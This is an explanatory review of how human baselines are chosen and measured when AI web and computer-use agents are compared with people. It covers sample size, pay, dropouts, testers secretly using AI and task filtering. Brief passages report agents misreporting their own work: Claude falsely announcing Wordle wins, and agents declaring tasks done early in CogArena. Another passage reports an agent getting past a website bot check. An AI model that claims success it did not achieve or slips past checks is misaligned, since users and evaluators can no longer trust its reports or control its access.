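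Thomas and colleagues chose challenges that would be easy for people and hard for AI, such as dragging sliders to exact positions, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence about web use in general. The result still shows that ordinary paid participants can be very reliable when instructions are clear and each challenge tests one simple thing. At least one agent failure had nothing to do with ability, because Claude refused to tick a box confirming that it was human, while the other models ticked it.

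### Long tasks across several websites

People do far worse when a task has many parts and the scoring requires all of them to be right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, built 420 tasks from 108 real websites and tested people and agents on 198 of them. In one of the harder tasks, the user is writing a science-fiction script and wants source material:

- five science-fiction films rated above 7.5 on the film site IMDb
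- the community rating of each film on Letterboxd, another film site, and the narrative techniques that reviewers mention
- three related books, with the philosophical topics that readers discuss
- five research papers on AI ethics or machine consciousness, each with more than 100 citations
- two YouTube videos analysing the films, each over 15 minutes long and with more than 100,000 views

With all the titles, names, ratings, links and abstracts that the user asks for, a full answer has 85 entries.

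Twelve graduate students in computer science attempted the tasks, with a limit of one hour for each. They completed 10.0 percent, had a partial score of 35.0 percent and took 16.3 minutes on average. The agent with the highest success rate, a commercial product called Manus, completed 8.0 percent. The difference is about four of the 198 tasks, which is too small to mean much given the variation that Xu and colleagues report. A browser agent called Comet had a higher partial score than the students, at 48.0 percent, but completed only 6.0 percent of the tasks in full. The commercial agents date from late 2025. Xu and colleagues say they included the human score to show how hard the tasks are, and advise against using it for a direct comparison.

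The testers' skill does not explain why people did so much worse here than on OSWorld. Both groups studied computer science, and the CAP testers were better prepared because they had helped vet the tasks and had carried them out on the live websites to check that they were workable. The time limit probably does not explain the gap either. Attempts averaged 16 of the 60 minutes allowed, so most must have ended because the student was satisfied or had given up.

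Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The GIMP task is scored on whether the background is green. In CAP, an AI judge goes through a checklist, and a task counts as complete only if the answer passes every item, including the format. Many items also require a link to a source page that supports the answer. A person who filtered a list of films by rating may see no reason to prove it, and can fail the task as a result. Some of these failures come from not documenting the work, so they are weak evidence of whether the person can operate a website.

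Xu and colleagues also audited the failed human attempts by hand. They report that people could do the individual steps but typically missed one requirement somewhere in a long task. People made similar lapses in the long web searches of *Mind2Web 2*, but this explanation is hard to reconcile with the students' other scores. An average CAP task has seven complicated actions, such as dragging a map or setting a range of dates, and four things to read from the screen, such as a trend in a chart. Someone who missed only one of these 11 would get about 90 percent right, but the students averaged 35 percent on the actions and 34 percent on the reading. One omission may have counted several times, because failing a required check can invalidate the results that depend on it. Otherwise, people must have missed much more than the audit suggests.

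The students may not have had much reason to recheck answers with dozens of entries. The researchers paid their annotators $1 for each task they vetted. If the students got the same rate for the human test, they earned less than $4 an hour.

The judge seems fairly reliable. On a sample of 100 answers, half from the students and half from Comet, human graders agreed with 96 of its verdicts. In the other four, the judge accepted an answer that the human grader rejected. Since it accepted only 17 answers in all, the true success rates may be lower than the published ones.

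The claim that people would fail too is true for tasks like these, but people and agents had somewhat different weaknesses. The students did about equally well on the actions and on the reading, while all five commercial agents did worse on the reading. Agents were weakest at reading exact values from charts, where their average score was zero.

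## Who should the human baseline be, and how should it be measured?

The human scores in the last two sections come from question-writers, computer science students, one Windows user and small groups of paid volunteers. A score from any of these groups can mislead readers who take it as a score for people in general. How researchers combine individual results matters as much, because the same results can produce a human score of 50 percent or 97 percent.

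Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind BrowseComp, drew on the literature about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist of recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. In *Position*, they used it to assess 115 baselines from studies of AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "super-human" performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists some of the faults the review found: samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

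*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological skills, is a good example of how to document a human baseline. It asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why. *LiveBrowseComp* and OSWorld would both fall short on reporting the number of participants.

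### Lessons from language tests

Researchers had trouble with human baselines in language tests before web agents became common. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English comprehension tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them. But on almost all the tasks, the systems took the full test while people took a small sample of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 questions, about 3 percent of the test.

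Some of the arrangements favored people. For most tasks, the researchers scored the majority answer of several workers, which tends to be better than a typical worker's answer. For six tasks, they also admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round.

Other conditions lowered the human scores. Workers on one task earned about $3.60 an hour, and some of the answer keys were wrong. One BoolQ passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but "true" is marked as the correct answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A system can learn a faulty key's recurring errors from its training questions, while a person who reads the passage correctly is marked wrong. Since some flaws favored people and others favored the systems, it is hard to say which would have scored higher on a fair test.

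People can often disagree with a benchmark's answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 paid participants questions from nine benchmarks on common sense and social judgement. Participants agreed with the key 69.7 percent of the time on average, but only 45 percent of the time on a task about whether remarks were supportive, which is worse than guessing. The researchers deliberately chose subjective topics such as irony and morality, so people should disagree less on web tasks with a definite answer.

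### Average, majority or best

Suppose five people attempt the same tasks, and each has a 50 percent chance of completing any task, independently of the others. Their average success rate is 50 percent. On average, all five fail on 3.1 percent of the tasks (0.5⁵), so at least one person succeeds on the other 96.9 percent. If the tasks were yes-or-no questions, taking the majority answer would leave the group's success rate at 50 percent. If each person were instead right 70 percent of the time, the majority answer would be right about 84 percent of the time.

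Real people fail some of the same tasks, as they did on *Mind2Web 2*. If all five people failed exactly the same tasks, the share of tasks that at least one of them completed would also be 50 percent.

The gap can still be large in practice. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) paid 1,729 online workers to attempt puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most participants received five random puzzles from either an easier or a harder set, each containing 400 puzzles, and had three attempts at each puzzle. On the harder set, people solved 64.2 percent of the puzzles on average, but 98.8 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, even though only about ten people tried each one.

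The first figure is the average paid worker's score, and the second shows that people can solve nearly all of the puzzles. An agent that solved 80 percent would be well above the average worker but well below the group, so a headline writer could call it either superhuman or subhuman.

The average also hides large differences between people. About 34 percent of participants solved every harder puzzle they tried, and 17 percent solved none. If everyone had tried five puzzles with the same 64.2 percent chance of solving each, those shares would have been about 11 percent and less than 1 percent. Some of the difference arose because some participants left after a puzzle or two, but much of it probably reflects skill or effort.

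Human scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. People solved 47.8 percent of the harder puzzles on the first attempt and 60.2 percent within two. The best AI system in the comparison, built on GPT-4o, scored 42 percent with two submissions. But it generated about 8,000 candidate programs and took a majority vote before submitting, so it is unclear how many human attempts would be equivalent.

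Governments have begun to issue advice on this. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published a guide called *Best Practice*. The guide notes that the method of combining attempts affects what a test measures, and that baselines such as human performance should be statistically robust. It gives little other advice on human baselines and leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents.

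For most web tasks, the average over single attempts is the most useful figure, because a user normally gives an errand to one person or one agent. The "at least one" figure can show that a task is possible. Using it to measure performance assumes that somebody can tell which of the five answers is right, and the comparison is fair only if the agent also gets five tries.

### What a small sample can show

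If people complete nine out of 30 tasks, their success rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 17 to 48 percent. The interval is a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For K-BrowseComp's nine out of 60, it runs from about 8 to 26 percent. Halving the width of such an interval takes roughly four times as many attempts. Near a success rate of 50 percent, getting within five points either way takes almost 400 attempts.

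These calculations treat every attempt as independent, which is wrong when one person makes many of them. The Windows user who completed 74.5 percent of 154 tasks has an interval of about 67 to 81 percent, but that range only covers how the same user would do on similar tasks. It does not show how much users differ, and neither would giving the same person more tasks.

A sample can also be fairly large without being representative. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI characters stay consistent under questioning, compared them with 63 people. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others they know, and stopped when the human averages had settled. But each check compared the full sample with the same sample minus the latest wave of recruits. Most people were in both groups, so a large difference was unlikely. People recruited this way may also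 resemble one another however many take part, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

### Pay, practice and dropouts

LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10, or about $21 an hour for a session of average length on the harder puzzles. They also offered a $1 bonus for solving one randomly selected puzzle and describing the solution adequately. The pay was decent, but it gave participants little reason to persist with a difficult puzzle. As LeGris and colleagues point out, average performance shows how a paid worker "will typically do at the given pay rate", and paying only for correct answers might change it.

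It is not clear how strongly pay affects the human baseline. Declerck and colleagues suggest that the $3.60 wage may explain part of the gap between people and systems on one task. But better-paid workers did different tasks, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effect of pay from the difficulty of the work.

Participants also need to know how the test works. Before starting, those in *H-ARC* had to solve a practice puzzle and pass a quiz on the instructions, which they could retake without limit. This keeps confusion about the controls from being counted as an inability to solve puzzles. It does not make participants experienced users, so it would not have solved OSWorld's separate problem of testing students on unfamiliar software.

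Screening participants can inflate the human baseline. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) excluded 18 of its 293 submissions because participants failed comprehension questions, and 35 because they broke the rules, for instance by trying to access the solutions behind the task pages. That was sensible for a study of how people delegate work to AI. In a human baseline, though, the same screening would leave a score for honest people who understood the instructions, while an agent that misread its instructions would usually still count toward the agents' average. Researchers can report the human score both with and without the exclusions to address this.

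Dropouts create a similar problem, because the people who leave may be the ones who are struggling. On the harder *H-ARC* puzzles, 242 of 946 participants left early, and 13.3 percent of the expected results were missing. Counting every missing result as a failure would lower the human average from 64.2 to 55.9 percent, while counting every one as a success would raise it to 68.9 percent. LeGris and colleagues call both assumptions somewhat unrealistic, but they set the limits on how much the missing results could change the average.

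Rules for dropouts are more convincing when researchers set them in advance. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) had 240 people, in groups of 20, choose between roads over 40 rounds. Anyone who missed three turns in a row counted as a dropout, and the computer kept repeating their last choice. The researchers had also registered a second analysis that left out groups with two or more early dropouts. They barred people from taking part twice and state that their volunteers do not represent any wider population.

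### Testers who secretly use AI

Some human testers now get their answers from AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60 percent had noticed them, perhaps because they were better at spotting such answers or had seen more of them. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors, and none of these tools is reliable in every case.

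*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. It is hard to say how common AI-generated answers are, because automatic classifiers, signs in participants' behavior and participants' own reports give different estimates (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025).

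These studies mostly cover surveys and written answers, where an odd phrase can reveal who wrote the text. A web search with a one-line answer leaves fewer clues, because a correct paper title looks the same whoever found it.

When human testers secretly use AI, their score moves toward the AI's, so the gap between people and agents looks smaller than it is. Suppose people complete 30 percent of a set of tasks by themselves, an AI completes 80 percent, and one tester in five submits the AI's work. The measured human score is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 40 percent. On tasks where the AI does worse than people, the same cheating would lower the human score instead.

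### Baselines that nobody measured

Some comparisons use no human data. *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, the Bank for International Settlements paper on Wordle and two other newspaper games, describes the games as easy for people and cites their popularity as a sign of this. The researchers tested no human players. They compare OpenAI's o1 model, when it receives perfect feedback, with a skilled human player, but describe this as "our personal assessment".

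The lack of a human baseline weakens some findings more than others. Claude, operating the computer itself, solved 17 of 63 Wordle puzzles. In 42 of the other 46 games, it wrongly announced that it had won. In one of those, it had typed further guesses without deleting an invalid entry, WALKM, from the board. Nearly any human player would presumably notice this.

It is much less obvious how often people win. When o1 received a screenshot of the board after each guess, it solved 50 of the 63 puzzles, or 79 percent. Without a human score for the same puzzles, we can't tell whether that is good.

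A quiz about faces in the news is even harder to interpret. Claude identified 37 of 52 people from their photographs, sometimes with a hint. The paper lists mistaking the basketball player Bronny James for Austin Reaves, another player, among Claude's most significant errors, but plenty of newspaper readers would not recognize either of them. Claude may have beaten the average reader, and testing a few dozen volunteers could have shown whether it did.

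*CogArena* uses human baselines that are partly measured and partly assumed. It took most of its human scores from earlier experiments, as the first section described, but the researchers chose the target themselves for four of its 31 scored baselines. They plan to replace both kinds of score by testing people on *CogArena*'s versions of the tasks.

### Which people to test

The right reference group depends on the claim. "People would fail too" is normally a claim about ordinary ability, so it should be tested with ordinary people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends giving the same instructions and tools as the AI gets to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms,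 which is more informative than whether it beats the average.

Romero and colleagues would use the whole world population as the baseline. They assign each question a level, *L* = −log_B(*p*), where *p* is the proportion of all people who could answer it. If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

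Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so some researchers use a language model to adjust the results of existing tests for differences such as age, schooling and language. They checked some of these adjustments against real subgroups and report low errors for the best methods. This is promising for school-style questions, but the checks can cover only groups that appear in the data. It also seems risky to let an AI estimate the human standard for judging AI.

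For everyday web tasks, both groups are probably too broad, and regular web users are a better baseline. People who never use a browser would lower the human score, but they are not the people whose online shopping an agent would take over.

Claims about replacing workers require a comparison with people who do the job for pay, and it matters which of them are chosen. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. Excluding a set of tasks that take only seconds, the professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. On problems in the software of METR, the AI-testing organization where the researchers work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

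Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. An employer should therefore draw different conclusions from the same agent's results when considering replacing a contractor than when considering replacing a long-serving programmer. Calling both "professionals" hides a difference in familiarity with the code that is larger than many differences in skill.

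Ordinary users are a poor standard for dangerous skills, such as those needed to make a biological weapon. Nearly all of them would fail, so an AI could beat them and still be incapable of serious harm. A comparison with trained experts is more informative, which makes the qualifications that *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for especially important. (Whether AI helps a novice do something dangerous is a separate question. Answering it takes a trial in which some novices have the AI and others do not.)

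### A fair baseline for 100 web tasks

Suppose researchers want to know whether ordinary web users would fail the tasks that agents fail. One workable design, which a small team could afford, is as follows:

- **People.** Recruit 100 adults who use the web every week, with a mix of ages and education that matches web users in the country. Exclude anyone who helped to write or check the tasks.
- **Tasks.** Have a separate group try the 100 tasks first. Repair unclear instructions and faulty answers, then fix the wording and scoring before the real test begins.
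- **Attempts.** Give each person two practice tasks and then ten of the 100 at random, arranged so that ten different people attempt each task. Run the agent ten times on each task, starting afresh every time. Allow both 30 minutes and one submission per attempt.
- **Pay.** Offer $20 an hour and $2 for each task completed correctly. If attempts average ten minutes, the 1,000 human attempts take about 167 hours and cost about $3,300 in wages and at most $2,000 in bonuses, plus a little for the practice tasks.
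- **Use of AI.** Ban AI assistants and record people's screens with their consent. Have 20 of the participants, chosen at random, work in a supervised room. If the other 80 do much better, some of them may be cheating, though a group of 20 would reveal only cheating on a large scale.
- **Dropouts.** Count unfinished tasks as failures in the main result, then recalculate the score with those tasks counted as successes. Publish this rule before testing anyone.

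Ten people would be easier to recruit and could produce the same 1,000 attempts if each did all 100 tasks. But if people's success rates typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, the choice of people alone would make the measured average uncertain by about 12 points either way. With 100 people, it would be uncertain by about four.

The researchers should publish the average for people and for the agent, the spread between individuals, the number of tasks that at least one person completed, and the results for each task. If the agent usually fails 40 of the tasks and most people complete 35 of those, the claim is false for ordinary web users, even if the agent has a higher average across all 100 tasks.

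## Do the agent and the person face the same task?

The agent and the person usually face different tasks, even when they receive the same instruction. They may differ in what they see, what they can do, what they remember, how much they have practised and how much time they are allowed. Some of these differences favor the person and others favor the agent, so a single comparison can be unfair to both.

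### What each of them sees

One of the psychology experiments in *CogArena* shows 200 moving dots for two seconds. Some of the dots drift the same way while the rest move at random, and the participant has to name the direction of the drift. A person watches the dots move. The agents received one still screenshot per step, and a still picture contains no motion. People answer faster when more of the dots move together, but none of the 21 agent sessions with enough data to test showed this pattern. A person looking at a single photograph of the dots would have to guess too, so this condition strongly favors people. (One model, Gemini 3 Flash, still did better than chance in nine of its ten sessions, so some clue to the direction seems to have reached it.)

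Most web pages don't move, so a screenshot of them loses much less. The researchers also reran four of the experiments without screenshots, giving the agents only the page's text and a list of things to click. Scores fell by 31 to 53 percent, and three of the four drops were statistically significant. One of the largest drops, 49 percent, was on a task about spotting phishing emails, even though the text contained everything the agent needed to judge them. The agents probably use screenshots to keep track of where they are on a page as well as to look at pictures.

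Giving an agent more information about the screen does not always help. Abhyankar and colleagues added a text outline of the screen to an agent's screenshots. A task in GIMP then took 17 steps instead of 49, but one in a word processor took 50 instead of 21. They tried only one task per program, so these numbers are only illustrative.

The timing of screenshots also matters. In most setups, two or three seconds pass between an agent's action and its next screenshot, which gives menus time to open. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cut this delay to a few thousandths of a second and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra slowed from 90 to 99 seconds per task. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later. A person watching a live screen would have seen the window open.

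It seems likely from this evidence that people would also do worse with an agent's view, but these studies do not measure how much worse. None of the human scores in the previous sections came from people working from still screenshots or text outlines, so they cannot show whether people limited in this way would do as badly as the agents. Testing this with a grocery order would be much more informative than using the dot task, where the answer is nearly certain.

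### Actions and tools

A person corrects the mouse's path while moving it, while an agent picks a point on the screen and finds out afterwards whether it hit the right button. This favors people on fiddly controls such as sliders. But an agent can send several actions at once. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited Astra to one action at a time, its score stayed at 91.6 percent but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds per task. Agents that can write scripts have a further advantage on some OSWorld tasks.

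The software that carries out an agent's clicks and keystrokes is sometimes faulty. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote a small program to record which clicks and keystrokes reached the simulated computer, and found several errors in widely used tools for operating computers. An agent could therefore give the right command and get the wrong action. If a human tester's keyboard had this fault, the researchers would presumably replace it and restart the test.

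Giving an agent a browser like a person's, rather than only a search tool, made little difference to its results in one test. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product, planning a trip or preparing a file. To pass, an answer needs an overall score of at least 85 percent and at least three points out of five on every part. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 25 of the tasks, once with only a search tool and once with a browser it could operate. It passed eight tasks (32 percent) each time, and its average score was 77.4 percent with search and 78.4 percent with the browser.

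The agent used the browser in ways that a search tool would not allow. It sorted a shop's products by price, changed the site's currency and entered trip details into a travel-insurance form. None of this got it more passes. However, eight passes out of 25 are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 17 to 52 percent, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. The tasks also require information and documents. A search tool may be enough for a task like recommending a backpack, but not for one like adding pasta sauce to a shopping cart.

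The choice of scaffold can affect an agent's score more than the browser did. Huang and colleagues ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna in three scaffolds at the same reasoning setting, and it passed 17 of the 77 tasks in one and 10 in another. In a fourth, OpenAI's Codex, it passed 25, although that run also used a higher reasoning setting. On OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues found that at a low reasoning setting Luna scored 14 points higher in Codex than in a simpler scaffold, but at a medium setting it scored eight points lower. A weak result may therefore reflect a poor match between model and scaffold, whereas a person chooses their own way of working and can change it halfway through a task.

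### Memory

Most scaffolds send the model a record of its earlier steps each time it has to act. At step 40, an agent can consult an exact account of the previous 39, while a person might only half remember which pages they had already checked. This favors the agent on long tasks. The agent also benefits from facts it learned in training, which let it answer some search questions without searching.

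The model has to process the whole record again at every step, which slows the agent down. In the agent that Abhyankar and colleagues timed, late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

A written record also differs from remembering what something looked like. In another *CogArena* experiment, the participant studies 50 images, then says whether each of 100 images is old or new. The four inexpensive models in *CogArena*'s main comparison did no better than chance in any of the 25 sessions with enough data. In the study the experiment is based on, people were instead asked to pick the familiar image from a pair, and they were right about nine times in ten.

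GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, reliably told the images apart using the same scaffold, though this was a single session. This shows that the task was possible under those conditions, so the cheaper models' failure is probably due in large part to the models themselves.

### Instructions and practice

Unequal preparation can create a performance gap between people and machines that has nothing to do with ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a clear example from research on grammar. Researchers compared people with language models on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where the reader has to match "are" with "keys" and ignore the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better. A year later, Lampinen pointed out that the people had received detailed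 instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received the test sentences with no preparation.

Lampinen then gave models a prompt with a few examples of the task, as a rough equivalent of the people's training. The models now did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. In this case, unequal conditions explained a published human advantage, though the result is old for the field and concerns models completing sentences rather than agents using computers.

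*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), a later study of nested sentences, kept people from practising by showing each of its 24 volunteers only one sentence. Each volunteer answered six questions about a sentence such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". When the sentences described plausible events, volunteers answered 83 percent of the questions correctly with one layer of nesting, 67 percent with two, 39 percent with three and 72 percent with four. The rise at four layers is probably due to chance, since each figure comes from three people answering questions about one sentence.

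Unpractised people evidently find these sentences hard, which fits Lampinen's explanation. But Madhusudan and colleagues did not train a second group for comparison, so their study is not a replication. It does show how much a model's score depends on whether it can reason before replying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 18 percent of the hardest questions about plausible sentences with six layers of nesting correctly when it had to reply at once, and 59 percent when it could reason first.

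Lampinen's correction helped models by giving them a few examples before a grammar test. On desktop software, the same correction would often help people, because the OSWorld students were beginners and some agents had trained heavily. If models should get those examples, people should also get an afternoon to practice with GIMP before an image-editing test.

### Logins and bot checks

People nearly always have better access to websites than agents do. Someone at their own computer is already logged in to the supermarket, the bank and their email, while an agent may start with no accounts or lose its login partway through, as Operator did during Lee's grocery order. Many websites also use bot checks to block automated visitors. When an agent gets stuck at one, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task.

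Researchers can leave out sites that block agents, as Xu and colleagues did when they built CAP. The results then better reflect what agents can do, but they overstate how useful agents would be on the open web. If researchers keep these sites and count every blocked attempt as a failure, the results understate what agents can do. Reporting blocked attempts separately would let readers calculate the success rate both ways.

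Bot checks do not stop every agent. In one *EverydayBench* run, the agent got past a check while looking up how customs officials classify a product, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

### Time and attempts

*CogArena* removed the experiments' response deadlines for agents so that slow replies would not count as missed. Agents took up to about ten times as long as people to respond, and about 12 times as long on the moving dots, mostly because the model has to process a screenshot before each response. Removing the deadlines is reasonable for studying how agents make decisions, but it also favors them, because their accuracy is compared with that of people in the original studies, who may have had to hurry.

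Time limits explain few of the agents' failures to finish. Of 400 sessions with the four inexpensive models, 233 failed at least one completion check, and only 30 of those ran out of time. In 191, the agent announced that it was done before the experiment had ended. These early stops are hard to blame on the conditions, especially since a script that pressed random keys reached the end every time.

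Rules about unfinished attempts can matter as much as the limit itself. In *EverydayBench*, Huang and colleagues discard any run that times out or crashes and repeat the task until one run finishes. Repeating a crashed run is fair, but repeating one that timed out gives the agent an extra chance. By contrast, unfinished searches counted against the people who attempted K-BrowseComp and made up most of their failures.

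Changing the time limit had a smaller effect on the tasks that Huang and colleagues used to compare browser and search. Without a browser, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73.5 percent with a 15-minute limit and 79.0 percent with a 50-minute limit.

Extra attempts are difficult to match between agents and people, because a person remembers the last try while an agent can start without any memory of it. Remembering helps people if they repeat the same task, while agents benefit if researchers run them many times and report the best result. *CogArena* ran each model through each experiment ten times. In 28 of the 40 model-experiment pairs, the model showed none of the expected human patterns in some sessions and at least a hint of them in others. Reporting only the best session would have made the models look far more consistent than they were.

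### Speed and cost

Abhyankar and colleagues describe a 2025 agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they estimate a typical user could do in under 30 seconds. When they timed one leading agent on 37 OSWorld tasks, planning and review took 75 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the program. Taking screenshots and executing clicks and keystrokes took about 2 to 5 percent, so speeding up those steps would have saved little time.

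The agents also took more steps than necessary. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the steps that each of the 369 tasks requires, and even the leading agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many.

Newer agents are much quicker, and the large gap in speed between agents and people in 2025 has closed, at least on short tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal and colleagues tested dozens of combinations of model, scaffold and setting on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8 percent, counting partial credit. The OSWorld students had a median time of 112 seconds, but they did a different version of the test, and a median is not directly comparable with an average, so this does not prove that Astra is faster than people.

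More reasoning can make an agent faster. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task and scored 34 percent at its low reasoning setting, but took 268 seconds and scored 58 percent at its medium setting. At the low setting, it kept repeating actions that did not work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it.

The choice of best agent changes when time and money count as well as score. Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, matched the score of Astra's high setting on OSWorld but took 4.4 times as long. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied with Astra for the top score, 91.6 percent, and took about as long, but cost 11 cents per task instead of 71. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75 percent to 60, but cost $7.39 per task instead of $2.91.

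At $20 an hour, a person who takes 112 seconds to do a task costs about 62 cents, slightly less than the Astra setting with the top score and nearly six times as much as Gemini. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the time someone spends writing the agent's instructions and checking its work. On a task that takes two minutes to do by hand, the checking could easily cost more than the agent.

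### When conditions should not match

Whether the agent and the person should work under the same conditions depends on what the comparison is for. An employer choosing between them should let each work with their normal tools. Making both fill in a spreadsheet by clicking each cell would be fair in a sense, but it wouldn't predict how well either would do the job. The employer should also count a lost login or a blocked website as a failure, because the job won't get done.

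A scientist who wants to measure one ability on its own needs to test the model and people under more equal conditions. For example, to test whether a model can understand a chart by looking at it, the scientist should stop the model from reading the underlying data with a program, and give people only the same picture.

The same test conditions can affect an agent and a person differently. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. Models matched or beat the average person on some of these puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side concluded that the models could not really reason by analogy. The other replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to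 count too, but they can look back at the alphabet on the page. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that the need to count may have hindered the models much more than the people.

The scientist could test this by giving the models a tool for counting. If they then solve the shuffled puzzles, counting was the obstacle, and if they still fail, the excuse is much weaker. Without such a test, a defender of the models could blame every failure on some side condition. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the opposite worry, that researchers may dismiss people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's as proof that it lacks the ability. The scientist has to apply the same rule for excusing errors to both people and models.

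Lee's grocery order was a fair test for a shopper deciding whether to hand the weekly order to Operator, because the shopper would face the same delays and interruptions. It was a poor test of whether the model behind Operator could read a shopping list. A scientist could test that better by leaving out the supermarket, showing the model and some people the same photograph of the list, and asking them which items were ticked.

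## How does the choice of tasks decide who looks better?

If researchers keep only the tasks that people can do and models can't, a person can score 100 percent on a benchmark and a model zero, even when the two are equally good overall. Researchers can do this honestly, because it is a sensible way to look for weaknesses in AI.

### Equal ability, unequal scores

Suppose researchers write 1,000 candidate tasks. A person solves 600 of them and a model also solves 600, but one's success on a task has no bearing on the other's. Both then solve 360 tasks (0.6 × 0.6 × 1,000), the person alone solves 240, the model alone solves 240, and neither solves the remaining 160. Their scores depend on which tasks the researchers keep:

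| Tasks kept | Number | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks the model failed | 400 | 60% | 0% |
| Tasks the person solved | 600 | 100% | 60% |
| Tasks the person solved and the model failed | 240 | 100% | 0% |
| Tasks the model solved and the person failed | 240 | 0% | 100% |

Adversarial filtering keeps a task only if existing models fail it. Here it leaves the person's score at 60 percent, because the person is equally likely to succeed on a task whether or not the model fails it.

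In practice, tasks that are hard for people are usually hard for models too, since a long or badly worded task tends to be hard for everyone. Suppose the person and the model solve 500 of the same tasks instead of 360. Each then solves 100 that the other fails, and neither solves 300. The person now scores only 25 percent on the 400 tasks the model failed, while the model scores 83 percent on the 600 the person solved. If they solved exactly the same tasks, the person would score zero on the model's failures, and the claim that people would fail too would be correct for every task in the benchmark.

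Applying both filters gives scores of 100 percent and zero whatever the correlation, as long as any tasks are left. The correlation affects only how many tasks remain, which is 240 in the first case and 100 in the second. Readers therefore need to know how many candidate tasks the researchers discarded.

Researchers can produce a similar effect without a filter by working only on tasks that interest them. Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested this claim, and that researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. In the example, ignoring those tasks would leave 480, each solved by either people or AI but not both. Tasks that are easy for people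 would then appear to be hard for AI, even though the two sets of results were unrelated.

### Keeping what models fail

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 difficult academic questions. The organizers tried each one on leading models before accepting it, and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The low scores at its release were therefore partly a result of the entry rule. (BrowseComp's writers checked their drafts against models too.)

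*FUSE* (2026) filtered the same exam in the opposite direction. It compares methods of picking the best of 50 AI answers, so it excluded questions where all 50 were wrong and no method could succeed. On the 649 questions it used, a single AI answer was right 52.1 percent of the time. Excluding those questions was reasonable for that comparison, but it means 52.1 percent is not a score on the whole exam.

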